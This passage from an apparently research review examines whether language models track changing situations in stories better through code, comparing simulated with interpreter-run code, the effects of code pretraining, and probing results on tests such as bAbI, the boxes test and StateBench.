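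Models can also rely on memorisation when they read code. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B could work out the results of classic routines such as the Fibonacci sequence, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the team changed a detail, even though the functions had no recognisable names. The models seem to have recognised the routine and given its usual result without following the code line by line. Something similar could happen with a story whose action functions have unusual rules, such as people dropping whatever they carry when they leave a room. Training on code also does not guarantee that a model can follow it. Code Llama 34B did badly on programs with only ten simple instructions.

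### Other tasks and newer models

*Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) compared code prompts with text prompts on a broader range of tasks, including question answering, summarising and judging whether a review is positive. It tested four styles of code, one of them built around a class, on GPT-3, Codex and text-davinci-002. With few exceptions, code didn't consistently beat text. The style of code made a large difference on some tasks, as it had on bAbI, and little on others. Madaan and colleagues had likewise found no single class design that worked well on all their tasks, although larger models were less sensitive to the design.

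Writing code without running it has become a recognised technique. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey of research on code and reasoning, devotes a section to it. One method in that section, CodePlan, has a model outline its reasoning in pseudocode before answering.

The models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun of the same prompts on current ones. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, though it uses harder, algorithmic problems. Its six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 17.2% when they reasoned in words and 17.4% when they wrote code and worked through it themselves.

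*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) varies the form of state-tracking problems more systematically. Its test, StateBench, presents the same sequence of changes in six ways, including variables in code, cells in a spreadsheet and people moving between rooms. For example, "Taylor moves to Bob's current location" is the same update as assigning one variable to another. Small models did far better when the changes appeared as English sentences scattered through unrelated prose than when they appeared as spreadsheet instructions. At the easiest level, the smallest models were nearly perfect on the prose version and close to guessing on the spreadsheet. The kind of English also matters, since Drożdż and Heilbron found that small models track entities much better in natural narratives than the numbered-boxes test had suggested.

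The strongest models in StateBench, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well when every change set something to a fixed value, as in "Alice enters the canteen". When a new value depended on a current one, as when a football goes wherever Mary goes, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far longer than any bAbI story.

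## Experiments that separate writing code from running it

The comparisons of code and English in the previous section left out the interpreter. Systems that do have one, such as Nye and colleagues' simulator, usually change the notation at the same time, so a gain could come from either. Separating the two takes a condition in between, in which the model writes a program and then works out for itself what the program would return. Tong and colleagues built their experiment around this condition. They gave every problem to a model in three ways:

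- The model reasons in words. The prompt forbids code.
- The model writes a Python function that solves the problem, then simulates it in words and gives the answer.
- An interpreter runs that same Python function, and the output is the answer.

The interpreter runs the same function the model simulated, so any difference between simulating and running it comes from how the instructions were carried out. The two prompts that rely on the model alone are almost identical, apart from the instruction to write and simulate code.

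The problems come from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic with long numbers, searching for a piece of text, and planning the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each problem has one answer that a program can check. None of the tasks is a story. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems three times with each method, for a total of 20,034 attempts per method.

| Method | Accuracy | Change from the row above | 95% confidence interval |
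|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% | | |
| Simulated code | 17.37% | +0.15 points | −0.30 to +0.61 |
| Run code | 48.84% | +31.47 points | +29.20 to +33.71 |

The first interval is narrow and includes zero, so any average effect of switching from words to code on these problems was probably smaller than one point. Results were fairly similar across the six models. Switching to simulated code changed their scores by between −1.2 points (GPT-4o mini) and +0.8 (Codestral, a model specialised in code), while running the code added between 23 and 37 points.

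### Where the 31 points come from

Running code can also hurt, since a model can sometimes answer correctly despite a faulty program like the football one in the first section. Tong and colleagues put both effects into one formula. Let C mean that the program gives the right answer when it runs. Let e be the chance that the model simulates such a program wrongly, and r the chance that the model answers correctly although the program is wrong or crashes. Then:

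```
error rate when the code is run        = P(not C)
error rate when the code is simulated  = P(C) × e + P(not C) × (1 − r)

gain from running the code             = P(C) × e − P(not C) × r
```

The gain from running the code is the share of cases in which the model simulates correct code wrongly, minus the share in which it gets the right answer from incorrect code. Tong and colleagues measured these at 33.08% and 1.61%, a difference of 31.47 points. This must match the gap in the table, because the formula only sorts the same attempts into groups.

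The programs were correct in 48.84% of attempts, and the models misjudged about two-thirds of these correct programs (33.08 out of 48.84). They recovered from only about 3% of the incorrect ones (1.61 out of 51.16). The true recovery rate may be even lower, because a model can ignore its code and solve the problem directly.

Other models also struggle with their own code. *ReMind* (2025) reports that five models all made mistakes when they simulated their own correct solutions to short programming exercises, and the weakest got only 55.3% right. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), supplying reliable intermediate results from a tool corrected 58% of such errors.

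The gain from running code varied a great deal with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Problems | Words | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1 task) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Work grows in line with the input (4 tasks) | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Work grows with the square of the input (16 tasks) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
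| Hard optimisation (6 tasks) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Ten other tasks | 106 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The score of zero with an interpreter in the last row looks suspicious, because the ten tasks include sorting, and all six models can surely write a program that sorts a list. It suggests that the models' answers didn't match the form the scoring expected. Without these tasks, the three averages would be about 19.0%, 19.2% and 54.0%, so including them doesn't affect the comparison between words and simulated code.

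The optimisation tasks matter more because they account for about 17 of the 31 points. The interpreter had access to five standard libraries, including PuLP, which solves a large class of optimisation problems. A program can call such a solver in a line or two and the interpreter runs all of it, whereas a model simulating the same line would have to work through the solver's steps in words. Part of the gain may therefore come from algorithms that other people wrote, much as CoRRPUS's best score depended on the hand-written `go` function.

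### How small errors add up

A model doesn't need to be bad at following code to fail this often. Suppose, as a toy example with invented numbers, that it carries out each step correctly 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that it gets ten steps in a row right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Over 22 steps, the length of an average Task 2 story, accuracy falls to about 32%. An interpreter carries out every step correctly, so its accuracy stays at 100% for a program of any length. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that the gap between running code and simulating it widened as they made the problems larger, for example by adding digits to the numbers.

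Assuming independent errors is a simplification, because some errors in tracking a story last longer than others. If a model puts Mary in the wrong room, the error disappears the next time she moves, but if it misses that she picked up the football, the football's location may stay wrong for the rest of the story.

How well a model simulates code also depends on whether it writes down the values as it goes. Three studies tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. *PAL* (2022) introduced a method in which Codex writes a program and an interpreter runs it. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, and *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) includes results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

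| Method | Codex | text-davinci-003 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7 | 16 | 39.1 |
| Write code, then answer at once | 23.2 | 22 | 42.2 |
| Write code, then work through it step by step | not tested | 45 | 94.7 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 63 | 96.1 |
| Write code and run it | 72.0 | 71 | 94.4 |

Writing a program barely helped when the model had to answer immediately afterwards. The large gains came from working through the steps, in code or in words. *PAL* presents its 23.2% result as evidence that the interpreter matters more than the prompt, but it seems to have compared a chain of thought that computes along the way with code that leaves all the computing to the end. A fairer test of simulation lets the model write out each step.

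With that allowance, Llama 3.1 70B simulated code about as well as it reasoned in words, and running the code with an interpreter did not help. The interpreter helped again on GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in the problems with much larger ones. There, Llama solved 47.8% of problems with a chain of thought, 49.7% by simulating code step by step and 68.0% by running it.

### Why code might do no worse than words

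Tong and colleagues also argue theoretically that code should be at least as good as words for recording a solution. They divide a written solution into a core and a surface. The core is everything that determines the answer, such as a rule for filling in a table and the table's starting values. The surface is everything else. In code, that includes variable names. In English, it also includes the choice between phrases such as "fill the table from smaller subproblems" and "reuse previous states". They assume that English has all the surface variation of code and more, and that none of this variation (the "nuisance" in their theorem) carries information about the answer.

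Next, they consider a simple predictor that gives each feature of the core and the surface a weight and adds up the results. Its average squared error is:

error = (error from the core) + vᵀ Σ v

Here v is the set of weights on the surface features, and Σ is the covariance of those features, which measures how much they vary. The error from the core is the same for code and English. The second term can't be smaller for English, because English varies at least as much. For example, if a single surface feature has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1 in code and 4 in English, the second term is 0.25 for code and 1 for English. A predictor that ignores the surface has v = 0 and does equally well with both.

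The theorem therefore allows a tie or an advantage for code and rules out an advantage for English. But it applies to linear predictors, and language models are far more complicated. It also assumes that the code and the English contain the same core, which is uncertain for stories. The faulty football program leaves out the football's last move, and the code in Dong and colleagues' worked example leaves out Joan's death. In such cases, the English contains information that the code lacks, so the theorem does not apply. Tong and colleagues list missing information among the ways their assumptions can fail.

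They also tested the idea on real models. They had a model translate its own code back into English, then added the translation to the original question and had the model answer it. Across three models, performance was not significantly different from when they added reasoning that the model had written in English from the start.

A more detailed test with Claude Haiku 4.5 was less favourable. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly with no reasoning added and 55.7% with its original English reasoning. With that reasoning translated into code, it scored 42.4% when the translation prompt had no worked examples and 50.0% when it had five. The code scored lower than the original reasoning at every setting, so either the code had lost something useful or the model was translating the reasoning poorly.

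### The frontier models

The six models in the main experiment are fairly small or old, so Tong and colleagues ran 350 of the problems on two stronger ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The reported percentages leave out some attempts, apparently those whose answers the scoring program couldn't read. The last column counts these as wrong.

| Model | Method | Correct | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy out of all 350 |
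|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning in words | 149 of 350 | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Simulated code | 145 of 350 | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Run code | 175 of 324 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning in words | 174 of 330 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated code | 116 of 158 | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Run code | 107 of 138 | 77.5% | 30.6% |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern as the smaller models but gains less from running the code. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are impossible to interpret because more than half of the code attempts are missing. In the reported figures, simulated code beats natural language by almost 21 points, but if the missing attempts count as wrong, natural language wins by almost 17 points. Tong and colleagues say that their results generally hold for frontier models. The GPT-5.4 figures support this, but one usable model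 on 350 problems is weak evidence.

### Letting the model fill the gaps in a program

An interpreter can only run complete code, and for many questions about language nobody can write such code. Li and colleagues give the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in an essay, where the counting is easy to program but detecting sarcasm isn't.

The solution is to let the model call functions that don't exist. The interpreter goes through the program in order and runs every line it can. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and it writes what the values should be after that line. The interpreter then continues from there. The following example, which isn't from the paper, shows how the method could handle a sentence from a story.

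```python
carrying = ["letter", "umbrella"]
sentence = "She put the letter on the table and went out to the garden."

left = object_left_behind(sentence, carrying)   # the model answers "letter"
carrying.remove(left)                           # Python runs this line
place = new_place(sentence)                     # the model answers "garden"
```

`object_left_behind` and `new_place` are undefined, so the model supplies their results, while the interpreter keeps the list of what she is carrying. In CoRRPUS, Codex interprets all the sentences before any code runs. Here, the model interprets each sentence with access to the current story state, which could help with a sentence like "She left it there", whose meaning depends on what she is holding.

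Li and colleagues tested the method on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because they are difficult for language models. Each prompt had three worked examples. To see how much the interpreter and the model each contribute, they also ran the code with only the interpreter and with only the model. The table shows the average accuracy of text-davinci-003.

| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
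|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 55% | 41% | 67% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| Interpreter and model together | 84% | 95% | 74% |
| Interpreter only | 48% | 80% | 18% |
| Model only, writing values after each line | 63% | 58% | 68% |
| Model only, giving just the answer | 57% | 50% | 63% |

Removing either part lowered the score by more than 20 points. The interpreter alone scored zero on 11 tasks, because the programs for those tasks included steps that Python couldn't run, and about 91% on the other 12. The model alone did worst on tasks that need exact calculation. On the language tasks, the full method only matched chain-of-thought prompting, so turning the problem into code didn't make the model better at understanding sentences.

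Two of the tasks involve tracking a changing situation. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, people swap things, and the question is who ends up with what. The full method scored 100%, chain of thought 72%, and the model simulating code with written values 71%. In Navigate, the question is whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Chain of thought did best there, with 94%, and the full method scored 86%.

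The worked examples explain much of the overall gain. In five tasks, such as sorting words, the same program solves every question, so the model only had to copy the program from the examples and change the input. These five tasks account for about three-quarters of the 12-point lead over chain of thought. When the worked examples came from other tasks, the lead shrank from 12 points to 6 with text-davinci-003 and disappeared with a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code.

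There is also a practical obstacle to using the method with CoRRPUS. In the version Li and colleagues built, the model can change simple values such as numbers, text and lists, but it can't change objects of a class the programmer has defined, such as a `Character` object with a location and an inventory. They say this could be fixed by converting each object to text and back.

### Tasks closer to stories

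He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, ran much the same comparison as Tong and colleagues on tasks that require updating a record. In one, the model reads a list of additions to and removals from a queue and has to say what is left, much as a reader keeps track of who is in a room. Another uses a table of keys and values, similar to a list of which person holds which object. A third, written in prose, describes space tunnels between planets ("A space tunnel links Ganymede and Wraith") and asks in what order a ship following certain rules would visit the planets.

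| Task | Model | No code | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | GPT-4.1 | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Queue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 84% | 100% |
| Keys and values | GPT-4.1 | 19% | 9% | 100% |
| Keys and values | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 27% | 100% |
| Tunnels, in prose | GPT-4.1 | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Tunnels, in prose | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 10% |

When the models simulated code instead of running it, each of the six scored within three points of its result with the ordinary prompt, averaged over all seven tasks. Running the code raised GPT-4.1 from 40% to 95% but Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 38% to 44%, largely because Gemini often didn't write a program when instructed to. The programs it did write were usually correct.

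The tunnel task shows the limit of using an interpreter on problems written in prose. Some generated programs missed connections when the wording was unusual, as in "Couriers frequently travel the tunnel that connects" one planet to another. The interpreter then ran correctly on an incomplete map. In the notation of the earlier sections, these are errors in T, the translation, and running code can only remove errors in F.

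*To CoT or not to CoT?* reports a similar contrast. On the easier deductive problems in ContextHub, a set of logic problems in simple language, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.5% with a chain of thought and 91.7% when it translated the problems into formal statements for a logic solver. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems in English, it scored 72.4% with a chain of thought and 70.0% with the solver. About 17% of its formal versions of the FOLIO problems were unusable, compared with 47% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

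An interpreter should therefore help most with stories like bAbI's, which are easy to translate into code and long enough for small errors to add up, and less with ordinary fiction.

### Why studies disagree about the form of the code

Neither Tong and colleagues nor He and colleagues found a benefit from having the model simulate running the code. Puerto and colleagues, whose models never ran the code either, found that a code prompt beat a text prompt in 11 of 15 comparisons, by as much as 22.5 points. Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results.

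Puerto and colleagues' code prompts kept the original text as comments, and scores dropped sharply without it. But the models in Tong and colleagues' experiment also saw the original problem while simulating the code, so missing text can't explain the null result. Puerto and colleagues' comments might still have helped by putting each rule next to its translation. In *PAL*, where an interpreter ran the code, removing comments from the worked examples lowered accuracy slightly, and replacing the variable names with random characters lowered it below chain of thought. Neither change affects how the interpreter runs the code, so the loss must have occurred while Codex was writing the programs.

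Model age is another possible explanation, since Puerto and colleagues' largest gains were with GPT-3.5. But the oldest models in the newer experiment showed no clear benefit from simulated code. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with it, and Mixtral 8x22B did 0.5 points better, which could be chance. These results make the explanation unlikely but don't rule it out, because GPT-3.5 is older than both models.

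Low accuracy could also have hidden an effect. Tong and colleagues' averages were around 17%, and when a model fails almost every problem in every format, no format can look better than another. But words and simulated code also scored about the same where accuracy was higher. On basic arithmetic, the models scored 46.2% with words and 47.3% with simulated code, and GPT-5.4's scores were 42.6% and 41.4%. He and colleagues' best model, o4-mini, scored 73% and 75%.

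The most convincing explanation for the different results is the type of task. Tong and colleagues' problems are already stated precisely, and the difficulty is in the calculation, which simulating code doesn't shorten. The board-game questions that Puerto and colleagues used require little calculation, but a model has to extract the rules from distracting prose before it can apply them. Writing the rules as code helps with this, but English can work too, since most of the gain remained when Puerto and colleagues translated the code back into English. The 22.5-point gain is also probably an overestimate, for the reasons given in the previous section.

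Code may also help when rules contradict common sense, which matters for stories about magic or strange worlds. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, studied *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules, so that lava becomes safe or the player controls a wall. In 45 situations, they measured how much more probability a model gave to the move that followed the current rules than to the move common sense suggested. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was −0.18 when the prompt stated the rule in words and +0.29 when it stated the rule as code, which no interpreter ran.

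Xu and colleagues conclude that code frees the model from the usual associations of words like "wall" and "lava". But the code prompt may work better simply because it explains more. It contains a function that spells out what the rule does, while the English prompt contains little more than "The Wall is You" before the request for a move. Testing an English prompt that explained the rule just as fully, for example by stating that the player now moves the wall and that walls no longer block anything, would show how much of the 0.47 difference comes from the code.

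## Tracking a story without writing the state down, and what training on code adds

Training on a lot of code might help a model follow a story even when the prompt is in plain English and the model writes no code. The CoRRPUS experiments gave little evidence of this, since Codex beat GPT-3 by only 1.3 points when both answered bAbI questions in words. On another test from the same period, however, models trained on code could track objects, while models without that training mostly could not.

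### The boxes test

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built their test around seven numbered boxes. Each item begins by listing what is in every box and continues with up to 12 operations of three kinds:

- A "put" adds a new object to a box, such as a watch to Box 1.
- A "remove" takes an object out of a box, such as a jar out of Box 2.
- A "move" transfers an object between boxes, such as an apple from Box 0 to Box 1.

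The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 held only a peach at the start, the right answer after these three operations is the peach, the watch and the apple. The answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

A program generated 2,200 scenarios using 100 ordinary nouns. Kim and Schuster asked about all seven boxes at the start and after each of the 12 operations, for 91 questions per scenario. They left out any operation that empties a box, because a sentence like "Empty Box 3" would let a model answer without the rest of the story. Most operations don't affect the box being asked about, so a model can get many answers right by copying the opening list. They therefore reported accuracy separately by how many operations affected the box. They also compared the models with a baseline that guesses up to three objects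 from the sentences that mention the box.

The original GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller text model trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening list. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) beat the guessing baseline throughout, and after seven relevant operations it still listed a box's contents perfectly more than a quarter of the time. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples used different words from the test, such as "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C".

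GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in its training on both code and human feedback. To separate the two effects, Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models, three trained mainly on text and three on text and code. The code-trained models did better as a group, including code-davinci-002, the version of Codex that Dong and colleagues used for CoRRPUS. That model had no training on human feedback, so human feedback can't explain the difference. Code is the most obvious remaining explanation, but OpenAI revealed little about how it trained these models, so they may have differed in other ways too.

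Oddly, the same Codex model gained only 1.3 points over GPT-3 on bAbI. The difference between the tests may be part of the reason, since a bAbI answer is a single place and a box may hold several objects. The version of GPT-3 could also matter. Madaan and colleagues used text-davinci-002 as their GPT-3, and Kim and Schuster count that model as code-trained. If Dong and colleagues also used one of the later versions, both of their models were trained on code, and the gap is no evidence about the effect of code training.

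Models trained mainly on text can learn the task with further training. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a text model with far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than GPT-3, on the boxes, and it then answered new items of the same kind almost perfectly. When its training items had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer ones. A copy of T5 that started from random parameters almost always answered that the box was empty. So learning from ordinary text had helped T5 learn the task, even though text models didn't show the ability without further training.

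### Adding code to an existing model

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeated the test in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, using open models whose training is better documented. They compared base models with versions that a developer had trained further on code. Each model received the same two worked examples and answered in English.

| Base model | Version with added code | Effect on the boxes test |
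|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B | Small gain, mostly for boxes with no changes or one |
| Llama 2 13B | Code Llama 13B | Consistent gain |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 70B | Consistent gain |
| DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Consistent gain |
| Gemma 8B | CodeGemma 8B | Small gain, for boxes with one or two changes |

The numbers before "B" are billions of parameters. The small gains mean little, because neither 7B Llama model beat the guessing baseline once a box had changed, and neither Gemma model did after more than two changes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the amount of training code matters as well as model size. DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion tokens of extra data, four times as many as Code Llama, and it gained clearly at a size where Code Llama hardly did. But the two families differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

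Mathematics is also highly structured, so Kim and colleagues checked whether extra mathematical training has the same effect. It didn't help consistently. A version of Llama 7B trained on arithmetic answered 5.85% of questions about changed boxes correctly, compared with 4.34% for the original, and neither did better than guessing. Llemma 34B, a Code Llama model with extra training on mathematics, scored 47.86% against Code Llama's 45.46%. Extra mathematical training made Mistral 7B worse in most cases.

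These results don't show that code is better than mathematics, because the comparison is uneven. One of the mathematics datasets was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's extra code. The models trained on more mathematics were built from models already trained on code, so the gains from mathematics may have been small only because code had already provided them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that training base models to follow instructions usually helped. The best model overall, an instruction-trained Code Llama 70B, scored 64.9% on changed boxes.

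The main result has a similar weakness. Each code version had more training than its base model, so its gain could come from the extra training rather than the code. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to train another copy of Llama 2 on the same amount of additional English text.

### Holding the amount of training constant

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, controlled for this by training small models (374 million parameters) from scratch. In one set of experiments, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0% to 90% were code. In the other, every model was trained on the same 132 billion tokens of English plus different amounts of code, and was compared with models trained on the same total amount of data entirely in English. They trained five models for each mixture so that one lucky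 run couldn't determine the result.

Training on code helped with some tasks and hurt others. It helped models translate sentences into a logical notation, in which "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes roughly `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)`. The harder test items put familiar phrases in new positions. On these items, in the simpler of two such notations, the trend line rises by 14.7 points from no code to all code when the total amount of training data is fixed. Arithmetic also improved, although with a fixed total it was best when 40 to 50% of the data was code. Models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, answering general knowledge questions, and working out what a speaker implies.

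Petty and colleagues didn't test state tracking, so their results neither confirm nor refute the boxes findings. They do suggest that code training might help CoRRPUS with T, the step that turns a sentence into an action, because T is close to translating a sentence into a formula. A code-trained model might therefore be better at filling in Python classes without being any better at following the same story in words. This would fit the results of Madaan and colleagues, in which Codex gained most from a code prompt and little from a text prompt.

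Kim and colleagues cite the most direct evidence about bAbI, an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) in which adding code to the training data improved scores on the bAbI tasks. Given this result and those for the larger pairs on the boxes test, training on code probably has some real effect, but its size is uncertain. None of these experiments used stories written by people.

### Which properties of code matter

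Kim and Schuster guess that code helps because writing a correct program requires keeping track of its variables. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the source of the StateBench test, examines short Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark and counts the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Many functions had very few such steps, but many others had a lot, so a model that learns from code gets plenty of practice with long chains of updates that depend on one another.

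Whether models learn to track state from those chains is a separate question. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which features of code improve reasoning by giving 14 open models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) extra training on different versions of the same material. They started with 120,000 programming instructions, which GPT-4o-mini answered with programs in ten languages. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on 120,000 general instructions with English answers, or on an equal mix of the two. The team trained and tested models 3,331 times.

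Training on code alone or on a mix of code and English gave the best result on 64% of the language tasks and 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks. The 64% should be compared with about 50%, because two of the four conditions, counting the models without extra training, included code, and one of those two would give the best result about half the time by chance. The English and code answers were also written for different instructions, so the comparison changes the content as well as the notation.

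The altered versions of the code are more informative because they all begin with the same programs:

| Change to the programs | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Rename variables, replace keywords or scramble comments | Usually a small loss |
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | One of the changes to the code's structure, which as a group cost more, especially in mathematics |
| Rewrite as pseudocode or a flowchart | Often as good as real code, sometimes better |
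| Rewrite as numbered steps in English | Generally the worst of the rewritten forms |

So the exact syntax doesn't seem to matter much, as long as the training data lays out a procedure's steps and branches clearly. Waheed and colleagues also found that shorter versions often worked as well as the full programs, and that misleading comments did surprisingly little harm. They conclude that, in general, damaging the structure of code hurts more than damaging its meaning. But their "structural" group combines pseudocode, which did well, with the English steps, which did badly, so the group average doesn't show this important difference.

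The poor result for English steps contrasts with Puerto and colleagues' experiment, where an English translation of a code prompt worked almost as well as the code. This may be because a prompt only has to make one problem clear, whereas training data has to teach a habit that carries over to other problems. Waheed and colleagues tested models on science questions, common sense, logic and mathematics, but none of the tests involves following a changing situation through a story. Some of the models, such as OLMo 2, had also already been trained on code. Their experiment therefore shows which kinds of additional training data help such models reason in general, and provides only indirect evidence about stories.

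Training data also isn't the only limit. The StateBench study trained small models directly on sequences of updates. Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, couldn't fully learn sequences that include swaps between variables, even at the lengths they were trained on. Another type of network, which carries a running memory from one token to the next, learned those sequences perfectly at those lengths.

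### Short stories and human readers

A model that fails the boxes test may still be able to follow a story. Kim and Schuster remark that nobody could keep seven boxes in mind while reading, though they had no trouble when they could look back at the text. Drożdż and Heilbron wanted a test closer to ordinary reading, and gave it to both people and models.

The stories are short and readable. In one, Lila is tidying her room and puts a postcard in a drawer, where she notices a letter. She then moves the postcard to a box and the letter to a bag, and takes a sip of water. The question is where the letter is. The five levels of difficulty range from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

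The differences from the boxes test all make the task easier:

- The question is where one object is, and the answer is one place. The boxes test asks for the complete contents of a box.
- In the printed examples, each object changes place only once or twice, compared with up to 12 operations in a boxes item.
- The stories describe familiar actions, so the wording is closer to the text that models learn from.

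Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one version, people typed the object's location, and in the other they chose between two continuations of the story, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. After the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, people averaged 75.3% when typing the answer and 79.3% when choosing.

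People's accuracy fell as the stories became more complicated, from 87.2% to 65.0% on the typing task over the four levels they saw. Each extra level of difficulty cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third. Longer stories also give readers more time to forget, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object the question was about. How recently the story had mentioned that object made no significant difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to follow.

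The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two continuations, rather than asking it to choose one. A model got the item right if it gave the correct continuation the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They used this method mainly for base models, which are not trained to answer questions. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose with size from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version was already about as accurate as people. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were near 100% at every level of difficulty.

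The models did almost equally well when made-up words such as "pothlard" replaced the objects' names, so they weren't relying on knowledge of where postcards usually go. But they might have used a simpler cue, because in several of the printed examples the wrong continuation has the character take the object from a place the story never mentioned. For example, after Dora puts a photo in a bag, the wrong continuation has her pick it up from a drawer. A model could reject this just because "bag" has appeared and "drawer" hasn't. Other examples do need tracking, because the wrong continuation uses the object's previous place. The scores for the smallest models may therefore overstate how well they follow the story.

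The comparison with people also favours the models, because the participants read under time pressure and answered from memory, while a language model can refer back to every word of the story as it answers. The result shows that large models follow these stories more reliably than hurried readers do, which is still notable because much ordinary reading is hurried.

#### Did Pythia learn from code?

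Drożdż and Heilbron's results seem to conflict with the idea that tracking needs code. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary language, and its 410-million-parameter version is less than a tenth the size of the smallest code-trained model that Kim and colleagues had found to do well on the boxes. But Pythia's training data, a public collection called the Pile, includes code, some of it from public GitHub repositories, and OLMo 2, the other family Drożdż and Heilbron tested in several sizes, also learned partly from code.

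The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need to specialise in code to follow simple stories. It can't show that a model could do so without any code in its training, a limitation Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. They suggest that the earlier findings may have involved large amounts of code because the boxes test resembles a program. If so, code training may help mainly with long, terse lists of changes and less with easy prose.

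### Looking for the story state inside the model

A model can answer correctly without having kept a record of the story, so researchers also examine its hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as Mary's location, from those numbers. A probe uses the activations directly, whereas Puerto and colleagues' memory test relied on the model's answers to questions.

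Probe results can mislead when most of the test cases are easy. Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which a probe recovered the contents of about three-quarters of the beakers after a series of pourings and drainings. For 62.7% of the questions, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had become empty, often right after an instruction to drain it. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and 3.1% of the others, so the 2021 result gave almost no evidence that the models tracked changes.

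#### A probe that does the tracking itself

Liu's 2026 experiment, the source of the first section's rule about carried objects, is more elaborate. He gave bAbI stories to Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the model's activations at the full stop of each sentence. He then trained decoders, which are probes that can also use sentence order, to recover where each person was and who held each object. He used a fixed rule to work out each object's location from that information.

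| What the decoder could use | Object locations correct |
|---|---|
| Activations from each sentence separately | 46.2% |
| The same, plus a general tendency for facts to persist | 67.4% |
| The same, but with the chance of a change depending on the current sentence | 98.1% |
| The decoder from the row above, without Qwen's activations | 98.5% |

The last row undermines the 98.1% as evidence that Qwen keeps an accurate record of the story. In that test, Liu replaced the activations with the vectors that represent the current sentence's words before Qwen processes them in context. The decoder did just as well, even though these vectors can't contain any record of earlier sentences.

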